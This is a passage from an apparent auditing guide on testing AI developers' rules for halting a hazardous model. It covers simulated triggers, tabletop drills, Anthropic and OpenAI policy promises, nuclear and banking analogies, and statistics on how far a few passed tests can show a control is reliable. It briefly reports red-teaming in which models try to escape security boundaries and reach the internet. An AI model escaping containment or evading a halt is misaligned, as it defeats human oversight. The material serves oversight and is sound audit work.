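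The third problem is that a full halt hurts customers who did nothing wrong. Some may use the model for work that is dangerous to interrupt, such as supporting a hospital. Managers can reasonably ask why they should accept definite harm now to test a control they may never need. A partial halt at a quiet hour answers most of this objection, and customers can agree in their contracts to take part. But if the developer decides that even ten minutes of a full halt would be intolerable, the auditor should record that, because a real halt would last much longer and the same managers would have to accept it within 72 hours.

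### The example control

The auditor enters an artificial score of 55% in the results file for a model whose result is due. The developer has told staff to expect tests at some point in the year. The stop order will go to a test copy, and the controller will tell the committee that it was a test as soon as a member acknowledges the message.

The rule now has a default under which staff withdraw a model after 24 hours. The auditor has the developer switch this default off on the copy, because it would otherwise stop the copy at hour 24 and the test would not show how long people take to order a stop. The default needs its own test, in which nobody gives the order, just as each of the blowout preventer's control pods needed its own.

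| Link | Pass criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The safety lead acknowledges the score | By hour 4 | Hour 3 |
| A committee member acknowledges the notice | By hour 24 | Hour 31, 7 hours late |
| External deployment stops | By hour 72 | Hour 50, on the test copy |

The report to the committee was the link that failed. According to the logs, the safety lead emailed the committee's shared mailbox at hour 5, and nobody opened the message for 26 hours. If the auditor had counted sending the email as notifying the committee, this link would have passed with 19 hours to spare. The phone numbers on the developer's contact list were correct, but nobody used them because the procedure mentions only email.

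After a member read the email, the committee and the person who orders the stop took 17 hours to decide, and the deployment team stopped the copy 2 hours later. The email went unread for more than half of the 50 hours. If someone had read it at once, the copy would have stopped at about hour 24.

Meeting the 72-hour deadline was partly luck. If the score had arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday before a public holiday, and nobody had opened the mailbox until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 87 hours would already have passed. With the same 19 hours for the decision and the stop, deployment would have ended at hour 106, 34 hours late. The default should prevent this, but nobody has tested it. The developer should require the lead to phone committee members until one answers. The auditor can then test this change by entering another signal at the same point on a weekend.

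The test gives little evidence about the live system. The copy had no paying customers and ran in one place, while the live model may run in several regions and on a cloud partner's machines. The person who stopped the copy may not have the same permission on every live machine. The fallback never had to take over, so the shortage of capacity at peak times remains. The auditor restarted the copy after an hour, which was too soon to learn whether a halt would last or who could end it.

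The 17 hours the decision took are also hard to interpret, because everyone involved knew by then that no customer would lose anything. They might have decided faster if they had believed the danger was real, or taken much longer if the order had cut off 40% of the service's traffic.

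## Exercising the people who must decide

In the simulated test, the committee and the person who orders the stop took 17 hours to decide, and they knew by then that no customer would lose anything. At some developers, the human decision may soon account for almost all of the delay. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes an internal system that halts a job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, which doesn't include the time people take to decide to send it. An auditor can test that decision by giving the real decision-makers an invented case and recording what they do.

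### Types of exercise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the main types of exercise in its *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006). In a tabletop exercise, people meet to talk through their roles in an emergency, without using any equipment. A facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions. In a functional exercise, which many organisations call a drill, people perform their duties in a simulated setting. For example, the committee would write and send a real stop order instead of only discussing it.

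A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and suits questions about authority, such as whether the committee may overrule the chief executive. But people tend to skip details in a discussion. A chief executive who says "we'd tell the cloud partner" has not shown that anybody knows whom to call. A functional drill exposes such gaps, but it takes longer to prepare, and a drill that starts with a stop order won't show how the committee would have reached that decision.

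Either type can be unannounced, meaning participants don't know the date. Surprise matters most when the auditor is testing who answers the phone and how soon a quorum forms. It matters less when testing a difficult judgement, because people can't rehearse an answer to a case they haven't seen. A sensible order is an announced tabletop exercise, then a drill, then an unannounced drill once the developer has fixed the obvious faults.

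### Writing the scenario

The auditor picks the decision to test, then designs a case that would force it. For the example control, a score just above the threshold works better than a score of 85%, which nobody could dispute. The case should use the developer's real launch calendar, a model that participants know, and the rule as it stands that day, including any weak wording found in the design test.

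Some scenarios should be false alarms. If halting is always the right answer, participants will learn to order a halt to pass, and the auditor will learn little about their judgement. A scenario in which a grading error clearly caused the score tests whether the committee can lift a restriction properly, with a written reason and the right person's approval.

Scenarios can also come from published policies. To test Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead, an exercise could begin with Anthropic clearly ahead and its safety argument unfinished, then add a report that a rival will launch a comparable model within a month. The auditor would record what evidence the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ask for before they treat the lead as gone. For OpenAI, the obvious scenario is another model that, like Astra, nobody can rule out as Critical.

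### Feeding in new facts

Real decisions rarely come with all the facts at the start, so the facilitator releases some of them during the session. Emergency planners call these injects. The auditor lists them beforehand, giving each one's time, supposed sender, channel and the response the rule requires. NIST's guide recommends a master list of this kind for functional exercises.

Good injects complicate the decision in several ways. A test engineer might report that someone changed the grading software last week, which could have pushed the score up or down. The head of sales might report that a customer will cancel if the launch slips. A committee member might lose their connection, so the others have to check whether they still have a quorum. At least one inject should be irrelevant, because people handling a real case would have to sort useful information from noise.

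The facilitator should not prompt the participants. If nobody asks whether customers already have access to the model, the facilitator does not raise the question, and the auditor notes the omission. It also helps to have everyone write down, separately and before any discussion, what they think has just been decided, because people often leave a meeting with different ideas of its outcome and polite conversation will hide this.

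### Who has to be there

The people who would make the real decision have to attend the exercise. A session with their assistants is useful training, but it gives the auditor no evidence about the decision-makers. If the chief executive sends a delegate, the auditor should record that the exercise tested the delegate.

At OpenAI, an exercise confined to the Safety Advisory Group would test only the advice given to the chief executive. The group's chair should attend because the chair has the final say on its recommendations. A member of the board's Safety and Security Committee should also attend because the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would need to take part, and some cases would also need the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

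The exercise should also include the people who would argue against a halt. In a real case, the head of product would call within minutes, so a safety committee that practices without that person has an easier task than it would in reality.

Exercises also have to keep up with changes in personnel. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the leadership can reappoint them. With one drill a year, members who join just after a drill could face a real case before their first one.

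### Scoring and fixing

The auditor sets the criteria before the session, for the same reason as in a simulated trigger. They should describe things that two observers would record in the same way:

- how long the group took to recognise that the trigger was met
- who gave the order, and whether that person had the authority
- whether the order named the model, the customers it covered and the time it took effect
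- whether anybody wrote down the reason for departing from the rule.

Criteria such as "the committee communicated well" leave too much to the observer's opinion of the people involved. The auditor should also decide beforehand whether the rule dictates the outcome. If it does, a committee that reaches a different outcome has failed, however thoughtful its discussion. If the rule leaves room for judgement, the auditor scores how the committee used the evidence and doesn't mark it down for a conclusion the auditor wouldn't have reached.

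A short debrief on the same day captures what people remember. The written report should then give every fault an owner and a deadline, and describe the evidence that would show it is fixed. The auditor should repeat the relevant part of the exercise rather than rely on the owner's statement that the work is complete. Overdue repairs should be reported by name to the board's committee.

### The auditor's own role

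An auditor can observe an exercise, design it, or run it.

| Role | What the auditor controls | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Only the scoring | Almost none, but the developer can choose an easy case or coach the participants |
| Design | The scenario, the injects and the pass criteria | Small, because choosing a test is ordinary audit work, as long as the auditor doesn't also advise on the right response |
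| Run | All of the above, and the conversation in the room | Large, because a facilitator's questions can lead people to the answer that the auditor then scores |

It is usually best for the auditor to design and observe the exercise while somebody else facilitates. Even a mild question from the facilitator, such as "does anyone want to say something about the existing customers?", can turn a failure into a pass. If a small developer has nobody else who knows how to run a session, the auditor can run the first one as training, give no assurance based on it, and observe the next one.

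Helping to write the halt procedure after seeing it fail is a more serious threat to the auditor's independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards bar internal auditors from giving assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An auditor who drafts the new procedure in March should therefore leave assessing it to a colleague until the following March. The auditor can report that the procedure doesn't name a decision-maker, but choosing one is management's job.

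### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to developing internal procedures for three kinds of incident and running exercises to make sure it was ready for them. The incidents were a pause in training after a model reached a capability threshold, a security breach involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) or vulnerability in a deployed model. An exercise could have used the policy's own pause rule as its scenario. The rule required Anthropic to stop training if a model under development became at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place.

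The promise did not specify how often exercises had to be run, what counted as passing, or who had to attend, and it did not require the results to be published. An auditor could still have tested it by asking for the procedures and the record of at least one exercise on a training pause. Anthropic had also committed to a third-party review of its procedural compliance roughly once a year, and the reviewer could have asked for the same documents.

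Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains no such promise. It lists eight governance measures, including the annual third-party review, a channel for reporting non-compliance and regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no exercises. The change log doesn't mention the removal. It describes version 3.0 of February 2026 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate summary, so the promise most likely disappeared then. Version 3.0 also dropped the broad promise to pause, which makes the removal of the exercises easier to understand. But the policy still provides for delays in some situations, and the same executives would have to order them.

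Anthropic may still run exercises. If one of its Risk Reports describes them as a safeguard, the policy requires the company either to keep running them as described or to track and report the change. An auditor should check the Risk Reports and the company's published roadmap of safety goals before concluding that the exercises have ended. But the outside reviewer can no longer report a missing exercise as a breach of the policy.

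OpenAI's promise was more specific. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) stated that the Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis", to build "muscle memory" and work out good default responses to foreseeable emergencies. The drills were also meant to stress-test the response against business and cultural pressures within the company. The Preparedness team, which did the day-to-day work under the framework, was to manage the drills.

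Whether a drill took place depended on the people it would have tested. The decision followed the framework's usual process, so a chief executive who didn't want a drill could have turned it down unless the board objected. The chair of the advisory group had little basis for insisting on one, because the minimum was only "recommended".

In the second version, OpenAI shifted its attention from drills to red-teaming, which it called the more durable approach. The argument has some merit, since red-teaming can run every day and the evidence from a yearly drill soon goes out of date. In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI describes having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a demanding test of containment, but a drill would have covered the slow step in the incident of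 20 September 2026, between the human review and the stop.

OpenAI's newer documents don't fill the gap. The Frontier Governance Framework refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. It also says the company may conduct a retrospective after an incident if one is needed. A retrospective requires a real incident, so it can't provide evidence about a response that nobody has yet had to make. This may change again, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An auditor should check whether the new text restores the drills.

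Neither company appears to have published the results or dates of any such exercise. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI held a drill in the 16 months between the two versions of its framework, or whether Anthropic has ever rehearsed a training pause.

### Regulators that score or expect exercises

Staff at nuclear power plants, like those at AI developers, must be ready to make urgent decisions that they almost never face outside drills. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses this problem by scoring the drills. Its drill and exercise performance indicator covers three tasks: classifying how serious an emergency is, notifying state and local authorities, and recommending protective action for the public, such as evacuation. Staff must complete each task accurately and on time, usually within 15 minutes. The indicator is the percentage of these tasks that a plant's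 staff completed correctly over the previous eight quarters, in drills, exercises and any real events.

A companion indicator measures how many of the plant's key emergency staff took part in a drill or similar exercise in the same two years.

| NRC indicator | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities handled accurately and on time | 90% or more | 70% to below 90% | Below 70% |
| Key staff who have taken part | 80% or more | 60% to below 80% | Below 60% |

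Green means normal oversight, while white and yellow bring more attention from the regulator. A plant with 120 opportunities in two years stays green with 12 failures and turns white with 13. Operators must identify in advance which drills will count, so they can't leave one out because it went badly.

An AI developer could copy this almost unchanged. Four exercises a year with three scored decisions each would give 24 opportunities over two years. Two failures would leave the score at about 92%, and a third would lower it to 87.5%, below the NRC's threshold for green. The participation figure would be just as useful, because it would show when most of a committee's members had joined since the last exercise.

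The NRC's indicator has weaknesses that would carry over too. Operators write most of the drills and count the results themselves, although NRC inspectors check their work. Most plants report green, which could mean that their staff are very good or that the scenarios are familiar. The pass rate also weights every opportunity equally, so a plant could score 95% while failing the only difficult one.

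European banks offer a closer comparison for decisions that cost money. Since 2014, EU law has required banks to keep a recovery plan, which sets out what they would do in a financial crisis, such as selling a subsidiary or raising capital. The plan includes indicators, such as a minimum level of capital, that show when the bank should consider acting. If the bank breaches one, its management may decide that action isn't appropriate, but it must notify the supervisor of that decision without delay.

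The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, encouraged them in a 2018 report on recovery plans to rehearse the plans in dry runs. In a dry run, managers work through an invented crisis using the plan and the bank's own reporting lines to find out whether the plan is usable. For instance, they may learn whether staff can produce the figures the board needs in time, or whether a sale that looks quick on paper would take months. The Single Resolution Board, which prepares for the failure of the same banks, also expects them to test their arrangements this way. These supervisors don't publish a pass mark like the NRC's, so a dry run gives them a list of faults to follow up instead of a score.

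The duty to report a decision not to act would be a valuable addition to AI developers' rules. In an exercise where the committee decides not to halt at 52%, the auditor could check whether anybody writes the notice and is willing to sign it.

### Hurricane Pam

Finding a fault in an exercise doesn't mean that anyone will repair it. In July 2004, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and Louisiana officials spent five days in Baton Rouge working through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. Participants came from about 50 parish, state, federal and voluntary organisations. The fictional storm had winds of 120 miles per hour and a surge that went over the levees around New Orleans. More than a million people left the area, and the storm destroyed 500,000 to 600,000 buildings.

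Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, about 13 months later, and much of New Orleans flooded. The exercise had helped in some ways. Rescuers took people from rooftops to patches of high ground, an approach planners had worked on in the Pam sessions. But the planning was unfinished, and a shortage of money had delayed some follow-up workshops.

Transport was the clearest failure. Officials knew that many people in New Orleans had no car. In April 2005, Louisiana's emergency plan made the state's transport department responsible for arranging transport for evacuations. *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, the 2006 report of a Senate investigation, found that the department had done nothing to prepare for this by the time the storm arrived. An auditor who looked only at the documents that spring would have seen a successful exercise and a plan that assigned the job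 to a department, and could easily have recorded the problem as solved.

Nobody can say how many lives a finished plan would have saved. In the exercise, water flowed over the levees and floodwalls, but during Katrina they broke, and no transport plan would have prevented the flooding. Still, Pam is good evidence that the report of an exercise can go unused while the danger it describes comes closer. When auditing a developer's halt rule, the auditor should give more weight to how many faults from the last exercise remain than to how many exercises took place.

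### Nobody loses a launch date

The main objection to exercises is that participants lose nothing by halting an invented launch. In a real case, they might lose tens of millions of dollars, a lead over a rival or part of their own bonuses. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities suggests that such motives can be strong even among people who take the risks seriously. OpenAI recognised the same difficulty in its 2023 plan to test its response against business pressure.

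The objection is right that passing an exercise is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks a committee is equally likely to halt or not halt a real launch. Suppose also that a committee that would halt a real launch orders a halt in 95% of exercises, and that one that wouldn't still does so in 80% of them, because halting an exercise has no real consequences. After seeing the committee order a halt in one exercise, the auditor should raise the probability that it would halt a real launch only from 50% to about 54%. These figures are invented, but the true ones would have to be very different for a single pass to be reassuring.

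A failed exercise is much more informative than a passed one. On the same figures, a committee that refuses to halt an invented launch has only a 20% chance of halting a real one, since people who won't order a halt when little is at stake are unlikely to do so when the stakes are high. Many of the faults that exercises uncover, such as two people each believing that the other has the authority, don't depend on courage and would exist whatever the stakes.

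Greater realism makes a pass worth more. If a better exercise reduced the 80% to 50%, a halt would raise the auditor's estimate to about 66%. There are several ways to move in that direction:

- The scenario can use the next real launch, with the finance team's own estimate of what each week of delay would cost.
- The head of product can argue the case for launching, with permission to argue as hard as they would in reality.
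- Participants can sign the stop order and write the message to the largest customer, which makes people think about consequences that they pass over in discussion.
- The chief executive can agree beforehand that if the committee halts the invented launch, the real one will slip by a day.

Only the last of these makes a halt cost real money, and most developers would refuse it. If a company won't risk a one-day halt for an exercise, the auditor has reason to doubt that it would accept a halt of several weeks because of a test score.

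The auditor can also look for evidence outside the exercise. They can check bonus terms to see whether the person who orders the stop is paid for launching on time. They can also check records of small delays, such as a launch postponed three days so that staff could finish a test, to see what the same people did when real money was at stake. Full-scale pauses, where they exist, are better evidence.

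### The example control

The auditor designs a tabletop exercise for the example control, and a facilitator from another company runs it. Six people attend: the safety lead, three members of the board's committee, the head of product, and the person who orders the stop.

In the scenario, it is 2 p.m. on a Wednesday. A new model is due for general release at 9 a.m. the next day, and 20 customers already have it in a preview. The model has just scored 52% on the hazardous-capability test, with a standard error of 4 points. The head of product argues that the score is within the margin of error and that the launch should go ahead. Half an hour later, the committee learns from an inject that a rival has released a similar model. At 3:10 p.m., the committee orders a full rerun, which will take 10 days, and believes it has dealt with the matter.

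| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The group recognises within 30 minutes that 52% meets the trigger | Met, after 12 minutes |
| Someone with authority gives an explicit order about the preview and the launch | Not met |
| All six, writing separately, give the same account of what will happen at 9 a.m. | Not met: three expected the launch to wait, two expected it to go ahead and one didn't know |
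| The committee records how it will treat a rerun that disagrees with the first score | Not met |

The rule doesn't specify whether deployment stops during a rerun, which left room for two plausible readings. The safety lead thought the default, withdrawal after 24 hours, still applied. The head of product thought the committee had taken over the case and that its order replaced the default.

If the safety lead is right, the launch goes ahead at 9 a.m. on Thursday because nobody has ordered it to wait, and staff withdraw the model at 2 p.m. that day. If the head of product is right, the public has the model until the rerun ends, a little over nine days after the launch. If the second score is also above 50% and the 72 hours start again from that result, the public could have it for more than 12 days. The rule was meant to get a hazardous model off the market within three days.

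The committee's doubts about the score were reasonable. A model whose long-run score was 49% would score 52% or more about 23% of the time. But the trigger is a score of 50%, with no allowance for error, so the rule required a stop. A rerun wouldn't necessarily resolve the doubt, because a model with a long-run score of 52% would fall below 50% in about 31% of reruns. Without an agreed method for handling reruns, the committee could see a 52% and a 49% and choose the lower one. Averaging the two would give 50.5%, which still meets the trigger.

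The auditor reports that the rule does not specify what happens to existing customers and planned launches during a rerun, or how to combine two scores. Management decides what the answers should be. The safety lead is responsible for making both changes within 30 days, and the committee's chair agrees not to approve any launch that a triggering score affects until the changes are in force.

To close the findings, the auditor needs to see the same six people apply the amended rule to a new case, because they all now know the answer to this one. In the next scenario, a model that customers have been using for a month scores 51%, a rerun comes back at 48%, and the head of product wants the model back on sale that afternoon.

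## How much a small number of tests can show

Suppose the developer in the example repairs its reporting procedure and then runs a simulated trigger every quarter for a year, and the control meets every deadline in all four tests. Management could truthfully call this a perfect record, but a bad control could achieve the same record by luck. A control that fails on 30% of demands would pass four independent tests about 24% of the time.

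### The bound after a run of passes

An auditor can calculate how often a control could fail and still have a 5% chance of passing every test. If the control fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For four tests, p is about 52.7%. A control that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all four.

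Statisticians call 52.7% a 95% upper confidence bound. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the 95% describes the testing procedure, under which a system with a failure rate above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the control probably fails half the time, or that there is a 95% chance that its failure rate is below 52.7%.

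| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one test a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 4 | 52.7% | 1 year |
| 8 | 31.2% | 2 years |
| 12 | 22.1% | 3 years |
| 29 | 9.8% | 7¼ years |
| 59 | 4.95% | 14¾ years |

At 95% confidence, it takes at least 29 straight passes to support a claim that the control works at least 90% of the time, and at least 59 to support a claim that it works at least 95% of the time.

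Other calculators may give different answers for the same four passes. A statistics page from the University of York uses 2.5% instead of 5%, because it treats the bound as the upper end of a two-sided interval, which gives a bound of 60.2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a shortcut doctors often use, which sets the bound at 3/n for n cases, but recommends it only for more than 30 cases. For four tests it would give 75%, which is much too high.

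If a control fails one of four tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate p at which it would have a 5% chance of failing no more than once. Solving (1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives p = 75.1%. Supporting 90% reliability at the same confidence takes 46 tests if the control fails one, compared with 29 if it fails none.

The auditor therefore has to decide which tests count. In the example, the committee read the notice seven hours late in the original simulation. Counting that failure with the three later passes gives a bound of 75.1%. The developer could reply that it has since changed the procedure, so the old result describes a control that no longer exists. Counting only the three passes gives a bound of 63.2%. The developer's argument is fair if the repair removed the cause, but a developer could make the same argument after every failure and never have a failure on its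 record. The auditor should decide before the tests begin what kind of repair restarts the count, and should report earlier failures even if the count restarts.

### Comparison with ordinary audit samples

Standard audit samples are close to the numbers in the table. GAO (2026), in the financial audit manual that US federal auditors use, sets a sample of 45 items with no deviations for a tolerable rate of 5%. This is smaller than 59 because GAO uses 90% confidence, since auditors also get evidence about controls from other tests. At 95% confidence, HUD OIG suggests at least 65 items for a tolerable rate of 5% and 35 for 10%. The AICPA's evaluation table, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, has no entry for four tests. It starts at 20 items, where a sample with no deviations gives an upper limit of 14.0% on the deviation rate.

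Auditors accept much smaller samples from controls that rarely run, but this doesn't show that four simulated triggers are enough for a control that has never been triggered. GAO suggests examining two of the four times a quarterly control runs in a year, which is half of everything the auditor's conclusion covers. Simulated triggers aren't a share of any such total, because the auditor wants to know how the control would respond to a future demand. GAO also classes these small selections as nonstatistical, meaning that the auditor can't project the result onto the items left out, and notes that other evidence often counts for more when a control runs less often.

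### Why testing the links one by one is weaker

The bounds above treat each test as a run of the whole control, from the score to the stop. Testing one link at a time is often easier, but the auditor then has to combine the results. If a control has five links that each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole control works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Auditors can also be too pessimistic when they combine links. Suppose each of the five links has passed four separate tests. The lower bound on each link's reliability is 47.3%, and multiplying the five bounds gives only 2.4% for the whole control. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same mistake in medicine, where combining several cautious bounds makes the result even more cautious. If the links are independent, the chance that all 20 tests pass equals the reliability of the whole control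 raised to the fourth power, which is also the chance that the whole control passes four tests. The correct upper bound on its failure rate is therefore still 52.7%.

Separate tests therefore lose nothing as long as the links are independent, but they can't show whether the links are independent. For example, the safety lead's email, the deployment team's permissions and the tool that starts the fallback model may all use one login system. An auditor who tests each of them while the login system is working will pass them all. GAO calls this kind of reliance a control dependency, and has auditors test the controls that other controls rely on.

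The same conditions can also weaken several links at once. Suppose each of five links works 98% of the time in an ordinary week, but only 60% of the time in the week before a launch, when everyone is busy and nobody wants bad news. Testing the links separately in ordinary weeks would suggest that the whole control works about 90% of the time. In a launch week, it would work about 8% of the time. High scores are likely to come from new models that the developer is preparing to launch, so the lower figure may be the relevant one.

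A shared cause of failure can make a chain more reliable than multiplication suggests. If every failure in the five links came from outages of the same login system, and that system was down 10% of the time, the control would work 90% of the time instead of 59%. Shared causes do the most damage to backups. In the readiness test, three people could stop the model, and if each was independently available 70% of the time, the chance that nobody was available was 2.7%. If a tenth of each person's absences came from events that took all three away, such as a team trip, that chance would rise to about 5%. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, includes a similar term, β, for failures that disable several parts of a safety system together.

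### A Bayesian estimate

A manager may care less about the bound than about how likely the control is to fail next time. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability, but it requires a prior, a probability distribution describing what the auditor believed about the failure rate before the tests.

The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, act like the numbers of failures and passes the auditor has already seen. The average failure rate is a/(a + b) before the tests and a/(a + b + n) after n straight passes. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the average after four straight passes is 0.5/5, or 10%.

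That figure is much more reassuring than 52.7%, although both come from the same four tests. Part of the difference is that the new figure is an average, while 52.7% is an upper bound. Under the same prior, there is still a 5% chance that the failure rate is above 36%. The rest of the difference comes from the prior, because the tests found no failures and the 0.5 in the numerator is entirely the auditor's assumption.

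| Prior | Average failure rate before testing | After 4 passes | After 29 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 25% | 6.1% |
| Beta(3, 1) | 75% | 37.5% | 9.1% |

The top three priors have the same average, and an auditor could describe any of them as neutral, but they lead to estimates between 10% and 25%. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%, so it suits something that nearly always works or nearly always fails, such as a wire. Four passes almost eliminate the possibility that it nearly always fails, so the estimate drops quickly. The Beta(2, 2) prior better suits a committee that works on some days and not on others.

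Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also find that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when nobody has seen a failure. They recommend using the available information and think it is "better to be candid than conservative", partly because cautious bounds can mislead people who later use them to make decisions. Suppose one control has passed all four of its tests and another has failed 10 of 40. The 95% upper bounds on their failure rates are 52.7% and 38.8%, so a developer that repaired the control with the higher bound first would choose the one that had never failed.

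An auditor who can't defend a complete prior can specify only part of one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method that requires only the probability that the failure rate lies in certain ranges. The method then finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with those probabilities could give. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the example control's failure rate is 10% or less, and specifies nothing else. Before testing, the worst case is a 55% chance that the control fails its next demand. After four passes, it is about 15%. If the auditor had put the initial probability at 20% instead of 50%, the worst case after four passes would be about 23%. The method makes the auditor's assumptions easier to examine, but the answer still depends on them.

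### The proof-test formula

Emergency shutdown systems in the chemical industry pose a similar problem, because they may sit idle for years while a fault develops unseen. Engineers run proof tests to find these faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, treats the standard IEC 61511 as good practice. The standard requires a calculation of the average probability that the system will fail when needed.

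The simplest calculation starts with λ, the rate at which hidden faults appear. If a test finds every fault and all of them are repaired, the chance that a new one is present is close to zero just after the test and grows to about λT just before the next test, T years later. The average over the interval is about λT/2.

Suppose the example control develops 0.2 hidden faults a year. With yearly tests, its average chance of failure on demand is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10. With quarterly tests, it is 0.025. Engineers grade shutdown systems by this number, and the lowest grade covers values from 0.01 to 0.1, according to Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021). Yearly testing would put the control at the upper limit of that range, while quarterly testing would put it well inside.

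However, tests seldom find every fault. HSE gives several reasons, including that some parts can't be tested while the plant is running and that some tests would destroy the part. Likewise, a developer that stops only a test copy won't find a missing permission on a cloud partner's live machines. Rausand and Lundteigen split the faults into two groups to account for this. If routine tests find a share C of the faults and a complete overhaul every T₂ years finds the rest, the average chance of failure is about CλT/2 + (1 − C)λT₂/2.

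Suppose the quarterly or yearly simulation finds 60% of the faults, and the developer finds the rest by completely halting the live service every two years.

| | Tests find every fault | Tests find 60%, full halt every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests | 0.10 | 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 |
| Quarterly tests | 0.025 | 0.015 + 0.08 = 0.095 |

Testing four times as often now cuts the figure by about a third instead of three-quarters. The 0.08 comes from faults that the routine test can't detect, so even running that test daily couldn't bring the total below 0.08. If the developer kept the quarterly tests and ran the full halt every year, the figure would fall to 0.055.

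The formula is most useful for planning. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains that IEC 61511 requires plants to use this calculation to set how often they run proof tests. A developer that wanted an average of 0.05 would need a test every six months if each test found every fault. If tests found only 60% of faults and the live service was fully halted every two years, no test frequency would be enough, and the developer would have to improve the tests or halt the service more often.

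### Assumptions that fail for a halt rule

The simple formula assumes that test conditions match those of a real demand, that the test reveals every hidden fault without causing new ones, and that repairs leave the system as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen, who list these assumptions, call them unrealistic but sometimes realistic enough. For a halt rule at an AI developer, they are often not realistic enough. The same is true of the confidence bounds' assumption that the tests are independent.

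**Tests influence one another.** The same people take part in each simulation and remember the previous one. The scenarios may also be similar, so a control that passes one will probably pass the next. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A control that fails 30% of the time then passes all four tests 70% of the time, instead of the 24% expected if the tests were independent. The bound on the failure rate after four passes is then 95%, the same as after one pass.

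Salako and Zhao examine this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers can run the many thousands of tests that such software needs. If the test results are independent, it takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests to show with 99% confidence that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. But if an assessor allows even a small chance that the results are positively correlated, the most cautious estimate of their confidence rises with the early passes, peaks and then falls. A very long run without failures may mean that the tests are too easy or that the people checking the results are missing failures.

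An AI developer could automate the easy part of its control with a script that stops and restarts a test copy 59 times in an afternoon. If every run succeeded, the results would seem to support 95% reliability. But if one engineer's permission is valid that afternoon, it will probably be valid for all 59 runs, so the developer would have good evidence about that day and almost none about next month.

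**The organisation changes during testing.** At one test a quarter, a developer would need more than seven years to record 29 passes. If 20% of permission holders left each year, as assumed in the readiness test, about one of the original six would remain on average. The early tests would mostly be evidence about people who had left, and probably about a different serving system.

Change also makes a constant λ unrealistic, because faults at a developer tend to arrive together after a reorganisation. The formula assumes that the control starts in perfect condition, but some faults exist from the day the control is written, and the email-only procedure in the example may never have worked. The formula is also accurate only when λT is small. If λ were 2 a year instead of 0.2, it would give a probability of 1 for yearly tests, whereas the exact calculation gives about 0.57.

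**A real demand differs from a test.** All the calculations above estimate how often the control fails tests. People who have halted an imaginary launch may not halt a real one, and more tests of the same kind won't resolve that doubt. If an auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that the decision-makers would act in a real case as they did in the tests, and assumes they would otherwise refuse to halt, the auditor can give the control at most a 70% chance of working, even if it has never failed a test.

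### Whether to report the numbers

Since so many assumptions fail, an auditor could reasonably leave the numbers out. Readers may take 52.7% to mean that the control fails half the time, or trust 10% because it looks precise. A developer can also seek a better figure by running more of the tests it expects to pass or arguing for a favorable prior. Control Global's *SIS*, a trade article about shutdown systems, raises the related objection that correcting the calculation for imperfect tests makes the result more accurate but does not make the system more reliable.

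But readers will still draw conclusions from "four tests, no failures" if the auditor leaves out the bound. Most people would probably guess that such a control works at least 90% of the time, and the bound shows that four tests can't support this, even if every assumption holds. The assumptions most likely to fail here, such as independent tests and realistic conditions, usually make a control look better than it is when they fail. An auditor can therefore use the numbers with more confidence to reject a claim that a control is reliable than to support one.

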